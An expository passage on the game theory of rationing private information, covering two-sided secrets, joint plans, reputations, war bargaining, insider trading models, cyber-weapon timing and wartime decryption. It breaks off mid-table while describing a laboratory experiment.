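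The proof for the persuasion version of the model uses a thought experiment in which chance sometimes erases the receiver's memory. At the long-run frequencies, each erasure restarts the game. An adversary who can cause extra erasures can put the sender in the same position as a less patient sender, and comparing the two positions shows which way the value moves with patience. Shaiderman also notes, however, that with a fixed state and noisy signals, the value per round of an n-round game need not move steadily in either direction as n increases.

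A game whose state changes does not always have a long-run value. Renault reports that the value exists if player 1 controls and observes the changes. It may not exist if the players' actions affect the changes and player 1's only private information is which of several such games they are playing.

### When both sides hold secrets

At Geneva, each side knew things about its own weapons that the other didn't. In the two-sided model, chance draws a separate secret for each player, and the two secrets together determine the payoff table. Let p describe player 2's belief about player 1's secret, and q player 1's belief about player 2's secret. The function u(p, q) is the value of the stage game if neither player uses its knowledge of its own secret.

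Player 1 can split p, which lets it replace u with its concavification in p. We write this operation cav₁. Player 2 can split q, and since it wants a low payoff, it replaces u with its convexification in q, the largest convex function that lies nowhere above u. We write this vex₂. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proved that over a long game

- the most that player 1 can guarantee is cav₁ vex₂ u(p, q),
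- the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to is vex₂ cav₁ u(p, q).

The first is never larger than the second. If they are equal, that number is the long-run value, and otherwise the game has none.

Mertens and Zamir found a game in which they differ. Player 1's secret is equally likely to be a or a′, and player 2's is equally likely to be b or b′, independently of player 1's.

| Secrets | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
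|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a and b′ | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′ and b | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′ and b′ | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. In the average game, every number in the Top row is either p − q or its negative, and every number in the Bottom row is either 1 − p − q or its negative. The four columns contain all four combinations of signs. Player 2 can therefore always pick a column in which both rows count against player 1, whose best choice is the row with the smaller number. So

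u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

This is 0 at the prior, where p and q are both 1/2. If neither player ever revealed anything, neither would gain.

If player 1 hides its secret forever, player 2 can reveal its own, which moves q to 0 or 1 and player 1's payoff to −1/2. If player 1 instead reveals its secret completely, p becomes 0 or 1 and player 2 can hide, which again gives −1/2. Player 1 does best by splitting p between 1/4 and 3/4. At either belief, u is −1/4 when q is 0, 1/2 or 1, and is never lower at any other q. No split by player 2 can therefore push the average below −1/4, which is the first bound.

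Now suppose that player 2 must finish revealing first. Whatever belief q it leaves player 1 with, player 1 can answer by splitting p between q and 1 − q, which average to 1/2, and u is 0 at both beliefs. The second bound is therefore 0, because player 2 can't hold player 1's payoff below 0 but can hold it to 0 by never revealing anything.

Each player would therefore like to wait until the other has finished revealing. If player 2 can adapt to player 1's plan, player 2 can hold player 1 to −1/4. If player 1 can adapt to player 2's plan, player 1 can get 0. In an endless game neither can be sure of revealing last, so no pair of plans lets player 1 guarantee a payoff and player 2 hold player 1 to that same payoff in every long game.

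With a fixed number of rounds the difficulty disappears, since every finite game has a value. Mertens and Zamir proved that v_n(p, q) tends to a limit f(p, q) as n grows, and that the discounted value tends to the same limit as the players become patient. The limit is the only continuous function that satisfies both

f = vex₂ max{u, f} and f = cav₁ min{u, f}.

One can read the second equation as describing player 1's turn to reveal. Player 1 splits p, knowing that player 2 can then either let play continue without further revelation, which gives u, or reveal something itself, which gives f. Player 2 chooses the lower of the two. The first equation describes player 2's turn in the same way.

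If player 2 has no secret, vex₂ changes nothing. By the first equation, f is then at least u, so the smaller of u and f is u, and the second equation becomes f = cav u, the standard theorem. In the Mertens–Zamir example, f at the prior must lie between −1/4 and 0.

The two bounds and the pair of equations extend to correlated secrets, where each player can infer something about the other's secret from its own. A player can then split beliefs only in ways that depend on its own secret.

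### Not knowing what the opponent believes

An informed player needs to know the prior as well as the state, because the splitting lemma's signal frequencies depend on the prior. Signals designed for the wrong prior can do a lot of harm.

Suppose player 1 in the hinting game thinks player 2's prior for state a is 1/2. Player 1 chooses Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, then plays the chosen row throughout. But the actual probability of state a is 0.8, and player 2 knows this. In 100 such contests, the state is a in 80 and b in 20.

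- Player 1 draws Top in 60 contests in state a and 5 in state b. Player 2 answers with Middle and loses 4 in each of the 5, a total of 20 per round.
- Player 1 draws Bottom in 20 contests in state a and 15 in state b. Player 2 answers with Right, gaining 2 in each of the 20 and losing 2 in each of the 15, a net gain of 10.

Player 1 therefore earns 10 over the 100 contests, or 0.1 per round. If it had known the prior, it would have given no hint and played Top throughout, which guarantees 0.8.

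Renault describes a model of this situation, known as lack of information on one and a half sides. Chance first picks one of two priors and tells only player 2 which it is. It then draws the state from that prior and tells only player 1. Player 1 knows which table applies but not what player 2 believes about it, and player 2's choice of columns can reveal that belief. Renault cites an example of such a game that has no long-run value, even though player 1 knows the payoffs.

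## Does hiding still pay when interests are not fully opposed?

In a zero-sum game, private knowledge never hurts a player who uses it well, but it can hurt when both players stand to gain from the same outcome. Player 2 then decides how far to cooperate, and may refuse if it thinks player 1 knows more than it admits. Player 1 may therefore do better by sharing some of what it knows.

### Being known to know

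Suppose a supplier and a buyer meet every round. Each names a price or declines to trade, and the supplier sells the buyer one crate of goods if they name the same price. All the crates come from a single stock, which is equally likely to be poor or good. The buyer can't judge the quality until long afterwards.

| Worth of a crate | Poor stock | Good stock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the supplier | 0 | 10 | 5 |
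| To the buyer | 4 | 14 | 9 |

If neither side knows the quality, they can trade at a price of 7 in every round, and each gains 2 on average. This arrangement fails if the supplier knows the quality and the buyer knows that it does. With good stock, the supplier would lose 3 on every crate, so it would stop selling, and the buyer would get only poor crates at 7 apiece. The buyer would have no reason to believe a promise from the supplier to ignore what it knows. A higher price wouldn't help, because the supplier wants at least 10 for a good crate and the average crate is worth only 9 to the buyer.

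They can still trade if the supplier first says which stock it has. If it says "poor", they trade at a price of 2 in every round. If it says "good", they trade at 12, but only in one round out of six. With poor stock, the supplier gains 2 per round whether it tells the truth or lies, since 12/6 = 2. With good stock, it gains 1/3 per round by telling the truth and would lose 8 per round by lying. It therefore has no reason to lie in either case.

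Each side now gains about 1.17 per round on average, compared with 2 if neither had known the quality. The loss arises because they trade good crates in only one round out of six, even though both now know the crates are good and a trade would benefit them. If they traded more often at 12, a supplier with poor stock would say "good" too.

### Joint plans

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied such arrangements in their 1968 report to the Agency. Renault defines a joint plan as follows.

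1. Player 1 learns the state and chooses a message, with probabilities that may depend on the state. It sends the message through its choice of rows in the first few rounds.
2. The players then repeat a pattern of rows and columns that they have agreed on for that message.
3. If either player departs from the pattern, the other punishes it forever.

Let γₛ be the pattern for message s, and let pₛ be player 2's belief after that message. Player 1's average payoff from the pattern in state k is A_k(γₛ), and player 2's expected payoff is B(pₛ, γₛ). The plan is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing its own strategy, if three conditions hold.

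- **Player 2 does at least as well as under punishment.** For every message, B(pₛ, γₛ) ≥ vex v(pₛ). Here v(q) is what player 2 can guarantee in one round at belief q if player 1 ignores the state and tries only to hurt it. The convexification allows for the fact that player 1 can use its knowledge when it punishes.
- **Player 1 has no reason to send a different message.** For every message s that player 1 sends in state k, A_k(γₛ) = φ_k, where φ_k is the most that any message would earn it in that state.
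- **Player 2 can punish player 1 without knowing the state.** For every belief q, q₁φ₁ + … + q_Kφ_K ≥ u(q), where u comes from player 1's payoff tables as before. Blackwell's approachability method then gives player 2 a strategy that holds player 1 to φ_k or less in every state at once.

In the trading example, either side can punish the other by refusing to trade, so u and v are 0 at every belief. The supplier's φ is 2 with poor stock and 1/3 with good stock. The buyer gets 2 per round after "poor" and 1/3 after "good", so all three conditions hold.

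### A hint that both sides prefer to silence

A joint plan can also reveal only part of what player 1 knows. Hart's *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1982) gives an example with two states in which player 2 has seven columns and player 1's rows serve only as messages, with no effect on payoffs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, in either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
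| Player 2, in state a | 0 | 4 | −5 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| Player 2, in state b | 0 | −5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −9 |

Player 1 wants player 2 to choose one of the first three columns. Suppose state a has probability 0.6. If player 1 says nothing, player 2's best choice is column 6. Player 2 then expects to earn 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6, and player 1 gets −1. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 chooses column 7 in state a and column 4 in state b. Player 2 then earns 6, and player 1 again gets −1.

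Suppose player 1 now sends "probably a" with probability 8/9 in state a and 2/3 in state b, and "probably b" otherwise. In 90 such contests, the state is a in 54 and b in 36. Player 1 sends "probably a" in 48 of the 54 and 24 of the 36, so the message raises player 2's belief in state a to 48/72 = 2/3. At that belief, columns 2, 6 and 7 each give player 2 an expected payoff of 1, and no column gives more, so player 2 is willing to choose column 2 as agreed. After "probably b", the belief is 1/3, and player 2 is willing to choose column 3 for the same reason.

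| What player 1 reveals | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0.6 |
| A hint | 0 | 1 |
| The state | −1 | 6 |

Both players prefer the hint to silence, but player 2 would most like to know the state. Silence, the hint and full disclosure are all equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the players will follow, as it does for zero-sum games.

Hart uses this example to show that two states can require three messages. If the states are equally likely, player 1 can get 0 and player 2 exactly 0.5 only if player 2's belief can move to 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. A joint plan never needs more messages than the number of states plus one. It doesn't need the extra message if no other joint plan would make one player better off without hurting the other.

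### A coin that neither side can bias

In Hart's example, player 1 prefers to give a hint and player 2 prefers to learn the state. They could toss a coin to decide, but if player 1 did so in private, it would always report the result it preferred. Aumann and Maschler solved this with a jointly controlled lottery. Hart compares it to a children's game in which two players each show one or two fingers at the same time. If the numbers match, player 1 gives the hint. Otherwise, it reveals the state.

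If either player chooses one or two fingers with equal probability, the numbers match half the time whatever the other does, so neither player can change the odds alone. In the repeated game, the players use two rows and two columns instead of fingers. The lottery gives player 1 an average of −0.5 and player 2 an average of 3.5. The players can produce other probabilities by repeating the procedure.

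Hart proved that messages and joint lotteries are enough to produce every equilibrium payoff in these games when players care about long-run averages. His theorem follows three things as play proceeds: the list a of player 1's expected payoffs in each state, player 2's expected payoff β, and player 2's belief p. A pair (a, β) is an equilibrium payoff at prior p exactly when (a, β, p) can be the start of a random process with these properties:

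- At every step, the average of the possible next triples equals the current one.
- At every step, either a or p stays the same.
- The process settles on the payoffs of an equilibrium in which player 1 reveals nothing more.

A message from player 1 changes player 2's belief p but leaves player 1's payoffs a the same. If one message led to a higher payoff than another in some state, player 1 would always send the better one in that state, and player 2 couldn't detect the change. A joint lottery can change a but not p, because neither player's choice depends on the state. In the example, the lottery first moves player 1's payoffs from −0.5 in both states to either 0 in both or −1 in both. If the lottery selects the hint, player 1's message then moves the belief from 0.6 to 2/3 or 1/3, while player 1's payoffs stay at 0.

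Hart's theorem describes the equilibria but does not prove that one always exists. Renault reports that Sorin proved existence for two states, and that Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk later proved it for any finite number. The later proof used a fixed-point theorem related to the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. Its equilibrium is a joint plan, so every such game has an equilibrium in which player 1 sends one message and reveals nothing further. Other equilibrium payoffs may require a longer exchange.

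### When delay is costly

When payoffs are long-run averages, the players can exchange messages for as long as they like without lowering their payoffs. If they discount the future, each round they spend on messages lowers their payoffs somewhat. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) studies two equally patient players when there are two states and player 2's payoffs don't depend on the state. Player 2 still cares about the state because it affects what player 1 will do.

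Pęski shows that if the players are patient enough, equilibria in which player 1 reveals information in a limited number of rounds can approximate every equilibrium payoff arbitrarily closely. The proof also requires that player 1's equilibrium payoffs vary enough. Without discounting, some games have equilibrium payoffs that cannot be reached with a limited number of such rounds. Even so, patient players who discount can typically reach more equilibrium payoffs than players who care only about the long-run average.

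*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Discounting* (Pęski, 2012) extends the result to more players, several of whom may have private information, under a further condition on the payoffs. In one example, players bargain over a pie with a cherry on it, and only the players themselves know how much they each like cherries. They can come close to any equilibrium payoff by revealing their tastes at once. In another example, the informed player may be an unusually tough bargainer, and some efficient equilibria require many separate rounds of revelation. In the zero-sum game, by contrast, player 1 never gains in the long run by revealing its knowledge in stages.

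### Gaining by being taken for someone else

In Pęski's bargaining example, a normal player 1 gains if player 2 thinks player 1 may be tough. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, introduced models of such reputations in 1982. In these models, the state is player 1's type, which may be normal or committed to a particular way of playing.

Suppose an established firm faces a different potential rival in each round. It earns 1 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the firm earns 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting, so in a single round a normal firm would give way. But rivals think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is a type that always fights, and they enter only if they think a fight is at most 50 percent likely.

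Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how much a normal firm can gain by always fighting, as the committed type would. By Bayes' rule, rivals who see a fight divide their probability that the firm is committed by the probability they had given to a fight. They enter only when they think a fight is at most 50 percent likely, so each entry that meets a fight at least doubles their belief that the firm is committed. If that belief starts at 1 percent, it is at least 64 percent after six entries and cannot double again. A firm that always fights will face at most six entries, however long the game lasts.

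In general, let μ be the prior probability of the committed type, and let π be the highest probability of a fight at which rivals still enter. The number N of entries then satisfies

N ≤ ln(1/μ) / ln(1/π).

If π is 1/2, a prior of one in a million allows at most 19 entries. In the example, a firm that always fights earns at least (94 − 6)/100 = 0.88 per round over 100 rounds, and at least 0.988 over 1,000. A normal firm can follow this strategy, so it earns at least that much in any equilibrium. The argument assumes that each rival cares only about its own round. A rival that planned ahead might enter and accept some fights to find out which type of firm it faced.

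The firm's reputation can last because rivals see every choice it makes after an entry. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player whose actions others observe only with noise cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type.

For example, suppose a manufacturer's customers know only whether each product fails. Careful work reduces failures but costs more. If customers never found out whether the manufacturer was normal or committed to careful work, their belief would still eventually settle, because it is a martingale. They would then have to expect almost the same work from both types. But then one more failure would hardly change their belief, so a normal manufacturer would gain by cutting corners. Customers who expected this would keep learning from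 the failure rate, which means their belief could not have settled.

The result shows that a reputation must eventually fade under these conditions, but a manufacturer may still earn a great deal from it before then.

### Showing strength and hiding it before a war

States that bargain under the threat of war have reasons both to show their strength and to hide it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each would win a war with probability 1/2, and fighting would cost each $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Private information alone does not explain why they would fight, because they could share it and find such a division.

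Fearon's explanation is that states also have reasons to misrepresent what they know. In his model, state A takes some share of a disputed good, and state B either accepts this or fights. Suppose that the good is worth $100, that each state would win a war with probability 1/2, and that war would cost A $10 and B either $10 or $40, with equal probability. B needs to be left at least $40 to accept if its cost is $10, but at least $10 if its cost is $40. If A takes $60, B always accepts. If A takes $90, B accepts when its cost is $40 and fights when its cost is $10. War is worth $40 to A, so A gets an average of $65. A therefore takes $90, and war breaks out half the time.

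Unless B can prove its answer, A learns nothing by asking how much a war would cost B, and the risk of war stays the same. If the cost were $40, B would say it was $10, because A would then leave B $40 instead of $10. Fearon uses this reasoning to explain why Germany could not simply ask Britain and Russia in 1914 what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

Fearon also notes that a state may have the opposite motive, to hide its strength, if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a state can have both motives at once, and uses China's entry into the Korean War as his example. In November 1950, American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops, but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. An open deployment might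 have deterred the American advance, but it would have exposed the troops to air attack.

In Slantchev's model, a challenger who is either weak or strong demands a share of a prize. The opponent can accept, or it can reject the demand and decide whether to arm further before they fight. His assumptions allow, for example, a prize worth 100, a war that costs each side 5, and arming that costs the opponent 12.

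| Challenger's chance of winning | Opponent does not arm | Opponent arms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak challenger | 30% | 20% |
| Strong challenger | 80% | 60% |

Arming gains the opponent 10 against a weak challenger and 20 against a strong one. It is worth its cost only if the opponent thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the challenger is strong.

Suppose weak and strong challengers are equally likely, and consider 80 crises. In one equilibrium, all 40 weak challengers and 10 of the 40 strong ones demand 45, while the other 30 strong challengers demand 77. After a demand of 45, the probability that the challenger is strong is 10/50, just low enough that the opponent is still willing not to arm. The two demands split the opponent's prior of 1/2 into beliefs of 1/5 and 1, as in the zero-sum theory.

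| Demand | Chance of rejection | Opponent arms if it rejects? | Strong challenger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40% | No | 57 |
| 77 | 91% | Yes | 57 |

A strong challenger would get 55 on average from fighting even an armed opponent, so it would rather fight than have the opponent accept its low demand of 45. It makes that demand only because the opponent may reject it and then fight unprepared.

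The probability that a strong challenger feigns weakness depends on both the advantage of surprise and the opponent's reply. It equals (1 − p)t / (p(1 − t)), where p is the prior probability that the challenger is strong, and t is how strongly the opponent must believe this before it arms. Changing one number at a time in the example gives the following results.

| Change | Belief above which the opponent arms | Share of strong challengers who feign weakness |
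|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| A strong challenger beats an unarmed opponent 90% of the time | 10% | 11% |
| A strong challenger beats an armed opponent 65% of the time | 40% | 67% |
| Arming costs 13 | 30% | 43% |
| The challenger is strong with probability 80% | 20% | 6% |

Feints are rarer when surprise gives a greater advantage, because the opponent needs less suspicion to arm. They are more common when arming is expensive or does little good against a strong challenger.

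If arming is too expensive to be worthwhile even against a strong challenger, or so cheap that the opponent would do it against anyone, the challenger loses nothing in battle by showing its strength. Hiding strength for use in a fight therefore makes sense only if the opponent has a useful countermeasure that it would not take without a warning. Otherwise, the challenger can seek better terms by showing its strength, but it has to do so in a way that a weak challenger would not copy.

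An opponent in this model cannot treat a modest demand or a lack of visible preparation as proof of weakness. Slantchev suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in such crises because they find it hard to hide their resolve.

The model also has equilibria in which strong challengers always reveal themselves. Slantchev prefers the equilibria with feints partly because they give the challenger a higher payoff, but that does not prove that real states play them. His reading of the Korean case also depends on the view that China would have preferred to deter the American advance. Some historians think China wanted to fight. If so, the advantage of surprise would be enough to explain its secrecy.

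## How have traders and states rationed secret advantages?

Company insiders face almost exactly the informed player's problem. An executive who knows of a coming takeover can profit only by buying shares, but buying them pushes the price towards the value the takeover implies. Economists have exact models of this problem and records of how real insiders traded. States leave fewer such records, and it is harder to use a secret weapon a little at a time than to buy shares gradually.

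### An insider among noise traders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of traders. An insider knows what a share will finally be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the share's expected worth, given that total. They can't tell whose order they are filling, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's.

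Suppose the market makers' uncertainty about the share's worth has a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the market opens only once, the price rises by half a cent for each share ordered. An insider who knows the share is worth $10 more than its current price expects to earn (10 − 0.005x)x dollars by buying x shares. The expected profit is largest at 1,000 shares, where the price rises by $5 on average and the insider expects to earn $5,000.

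In general, if the share's worth has standard deviation σ_v and the noise traders' order has standard deviation σ_u, the insider's expected profit is σ_u × σ_v / 2. The price absorbs half of the insider's information, in the sense that the variance of the market makers' error falls by half.

If trading runs continuously through a day with the same total amount of noise, the insider buys gradually and earns exactly twice as much, or $10,000 in the example. The price incorporates the insider's information at a constant rate and reflects all of it by the close. Kyle explains this using market depth, the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar. If depth were going to fall, the insider would use all the information immediately. If it were going to rise, the insider could first push the price the wrong way and then make unlimited profits by reversing the trade. Neither is compatible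 with equilibrium, so depth has to stay constant.

An insider who ignored the information could expect no profit at any belief, so u and cav u are both 0, as in Zamir's game. If new noise traders arrive in each of n rounds, the insider's total profit in a long game also grows like √n.

In Kyle's model, the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. The market makers draw the inferences but break even on average, whereas in the standard model player 2 both draws the inferences and bears the loss. The insider's strategy is also a best reply to the way market makers set prices in equilibrium, while player 1's strategy in the standard model guarantees a minimum payoff whatever player 2 does.

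### When the insider must report each trade

American securities law requires insiders to report trades in their company's shares. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, added this rule to Kyle's model. Noise traders' orders still hide the insider's while the market makers set the price, but the report reveals it before the next round. If the insider's order followed a fixed rule, such as 100 shares for every dollar of mispricing, a single report would reveal the share's worth. The insider therefore adds a random amount to every order except the last.

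*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) gives formulas for this case. With two rounds, each with the same noise as before, an insider who knows that the share is underpriced by $10 orders 707 shares plus a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 707. The random amount turns the purchase into a sale about one time in six.

An insider who sells an underpriced share loses money at first, but the report of the sale misleads the market makers, so the insider can buy at a lower price in the second round. The table shows the insider's expected profits after three possible first orders.

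| First order | Profit in round 1 | Market makers' estimate after the report | Profit in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 707 shares | $5,303 | $5 too low | $1,768 | $7,071 |
| No trade | 0 | $10 too low | $7,071 | $7,071 |
| Sell 707 shares | −$8,839 | $15 too low | $15,910 | $7,071 |

The total is the same for every possible first order, so the insider has no reason to replace the order drawn at random. Player 1 is in the same position in the hinting game when player 2 replies with the right coin tosses.

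Disclosure lowers the insider's expected profit over two rounds by about a fifth, from $8,776 to $7,071, averaged over everything the insider might know. The market makers also learn faster, picking up half of what the insider knows in the first round, compared with 31 percent without disclosure.

With more rounds, the insider rations the information. When k rounds remain, including the current one, the information accounts for 1/k of the variance of the order, and deliberate noise accounts for the rest. Noise therefore makes up 99 percent of the variance in the first of 100 rounds and none of it in the last. The total expected profit over n rounds is $5,000 × √n, which in a long game is about half of what the insider would earn without disclosure.

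This rationing depends on having only one insider. Gong and Liu find that two insiders who know the same thing reveal 90 percent of their information by the end of the first of two rounds, and three reveal 97 percent. Each expects the others to use the secret, so none can save it for later.

Gong and Liu (2011), in *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades*, study an insider who is overconfident or underconfident about their information. The insider may lose money in some rounds, but the information still reaches the market at the same constant rate.

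### Prices that wander because the insider randomises

In many finance models, share prices follow a form of Brownian motion, a continuous path with unpredictable movements. Kyle's prices follow such a path because he assumes that the noise traders' orders do. In *On the strategic origin of Brownian motion in finance*, Moussa Saley and De Meyer (2003) derived a related path without noise traders, using a zero-sum game of the kind Aumann and Maschler studied.

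Two dealers each post a price at the same moment. The one with the higher price buys one share from the other at that price, and both then see the two prices. They repeat this n times. One dealer knows the share's final worth, L, and the other knows only the probabilities. De Meyer (2010), in *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information*, gives the informed dealer's total profit as

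V_n = max E[L × S_n],

where S_n is the sum of n independent random numbers, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The maximum is over all ways of pairing values of L with values of S_n, and the best way is to pair high values with high values.

Suppose the share will be worth $0 or $100, with equal probability. The best pairing then matches $100 with positive sums, so the informed dealer's total profit is $25 over one round, $33 over two, about $230 over 100 and about $2,300 over 10,000. The total again grows like √n.

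The same random numbers describe the price, which De Meyer defines as the share's expected worth to the uninformed dealer. Partway through the game, the price is $100 times the probability that the final sum will be positive, given the numbers so far. If half of a long game has passed and the sum so far is one standard deviation above 0, the price is about $84. As n grows, the running sum looks more like Brownian motion, and the price becomes a smooth function of it. All of this randomness comes from the informed dealer trying not to reveal the secret too fast.

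De Meyer proved that the price path has the same limit under any trading procedure that satisfies five conditions. Two of these are that trades should not change when the unit of currency changes or when a fixed sum of cash is added to each share. Real exchanges violate both because they allow only prices on a grid, such as whole cents, and with a grid the path no longer has this limit.

The game is zero-sum and the informed dealer expects to win, so the uninformed dealer would do better not to trade. De Meyer attributes the uninformed dealer's participation to exchange rules that oblige market makers to quote prices and limit the gap between their buying and selling prices. Player 2 in the standard model cannot leave either, but in most markets without such rules a suspicious trader can.

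### What insiders' records show

If reported trades carried as much information as they do in the disclosure model, prices should move when the reports come out. *Are Insiders' Trades Informative?* (2001) found very little market movement in the United States, either when insiders traded or when they reported their trades. As a group, insiders tended to buy after the market fell and sell after it rose, and they predicted its movements better than simple strategies that did the same. Their purchases were more informative than their sales, and they were good at picking individual shares mainly among smaller firms.

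Huddart and colleagues offer deliberate disguise as a new explanation for trades that run against an insider's information. But the pattern in the records is weak evidence for it, because an insider who buys cheap shares and sells expensive ones would also trade against recent price movements. An executive may also sell to pay for a house, and a researcher who sees only the trades cannot easily tell which ones were meant as disguise.

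*Corporate insiders’ exploitation of investors’ anchoring bias at the 52‐week high* (2023) treats sales made in a sequence as attempts to disguise information that will stay useful for some time. This fits Kyle's gradual trading better than it fits random purchases and sales, but it assumes that insiders spread out their sales to hide what they know, which a test of the theory would have to establish.

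Insiders may also have a cheaper way to hide than trading at random. They file each report under a code, such as S for an ordinary sale. In *Insider Trading by Other Means* (2025), Avci, Schipani, Seyhun and colleagues studied disposals filed under J, for "other". Advisor Perspectives' *There's Something Fishy About Insiders' 'Other' Trades* (2024) reports that these disposals were the most profitable, totaled more than $3 trillion over the period studied, and had attracted almost no attention from prosecutors or scholars. For example, an insider can pledge shares as collateral in a forward sale, an agreement to deliver them later, and report the transfer as "other".

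The researchers suspect deliberate concealment, though high profits alone do not prove it. If they are right, these insiders profit because other people don't watch everything they do. In the standard model, player 2 sees every action and knows what it could mean, so player 1 can't profit this way.

The models of Kyle and of Huddart and colleagues also omit the risk of prosecution. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) adds this risk to Kyle's framework, where it rules out arbitrarily large trades. The paper also considers insiders who hide among other people's medium-sized orders. An insider who faces legal risk has two reasons to trade slowly, since a conspicuous order can lead to prosecution as well as a worse price.

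### Saving a surprise for high stakes

A state that has found a flaw in an enemy's computers may be able to use it only once, so it has to choose when to use it and can't ration it a little at a time. Robert Axelrod, in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), argued that the owner of such a resource should wait until the stakes are high, even if this means passing up smaller gains.

Axelrod and Rumen Iliev applied the idea to computer weapons in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). They describe a weapon by its chance of still working next time, which they call stealth (S) if its owner uses it now and persistence (P) if its owner leaves it unused.

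Let V be the expected value of having a working weapon before the owner knows the current stakes, and let w be the weight on the next period relative to this one. Using the weapon at stakes s is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

V is the value of the better of these two options at each possible stake, averaged over all the stakes that might arise. The threshold can be calculated if, for example, w is 0.9 and the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

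| Stealth | Persistence | Use the weapon when the stakes exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

High stealth favours early use because the owner will probably still have the weapon afterwards, and so does low persistence, because the weapon may soon be useless anyway. Rare crises favour waiting. For example, if the stakes are 10 in nineteen periods out of twenty and 1,000 in the other, the threshold with the stealth and persistence of the table's second row is about 124, so the owner should save the weapon for a crisis.

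Axelrod and Iliev apply their formula to Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet's persistence was low because it relied on software flaws that others might find and repair at any time. Its stealth was high because it concealed the damage from the plant's operators. The stakes were also high, and under the formula this combination favours prompt use.

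Unlike player 2, the opponent in this formula does not reason, and it discovers the weapon with a fixed probability whatever it believes and however often it has been attacked. A real opponent might realize that its rival is saving something for a crisis and take precautions when one approaches. In the formula, secrecy is also useful only for a later attack, although a state may gain by revealing the weapon to its opponent.

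*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines when states reveal secret military capabilities. Revealing one can give a state political influence in peacetime, but it also lets the opponent look for a countermeasure. The state loses little by revealing it if no good countermeasure exists, or if the state has another capability that could do the same job. Slantchev similarly finds that feigning weakness makes sense only against an opponent with a useful response.

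### Acting on decrypted messages

In April 1943, American codebreakers read a Japanese message giving the timetable for an inspection tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. American fighters could reach his route, but an ambush at exactly the right time and place might reveal to the Japanese that someone was reading their naval code. Reading that code had helped the United States win the Battle of Midway the year before. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, approved the attack, and on 18 April the fighters shot down Yamamoto's plane over Bougainville.

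The Americans prepared a cover story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had reported the flight. Bayes' rule shows why such a story can help. Suppose Japanese officers initially thought it 10 percent likely that the enemy had broken the code, and that an ambush had a 50 percent chance of happening if so. If they thought an ambush had only a 1 percent chance of happening with the code unbroken, the ambush would raise their suspicion to 85 percent. If they believed coastwatchers could have reported the flight, and so put that chance at 10 percent instead, their suspicion would rise to only 36 percent. The Japanese did not conclude that the Americans had broken the code.

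The evidence does not support the well-known story that Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect the secret that Britain was reading German messages. Churchill had learned from decrypts that a heavy raid was coming, but not that Coventry was the target. He returned to London on the evening of the raid expecting the bombers there.

When a decrypted message revealed an enemy convoy's route, British forces in the Mediterranean often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of the crews before attacking. This protected the decrypts by making it look as if the aircraft had found the convoy.

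## Do people hide information when they should?

Records of insiders' trades and wartime decisions rarely show what people were trying to hide, or how they could best have used what they knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives a participant the private information and can calculate what it should be worth.

### The Strasbourg experiment

In June 2007, Jacquemet and Koessler had 158 people play repeated games in pairs at the University of Strasbourg. Each pair played only one type of game: the hiding game, the hinting game, or a third game, called the full-use game here because the informed player should always use their knowledge. The informed player's payoffs, listed by column from left to right, were as follows.

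| Game | Row | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Top | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Hinting | Top | 9, 3, 6 | 3, 9, 0 |
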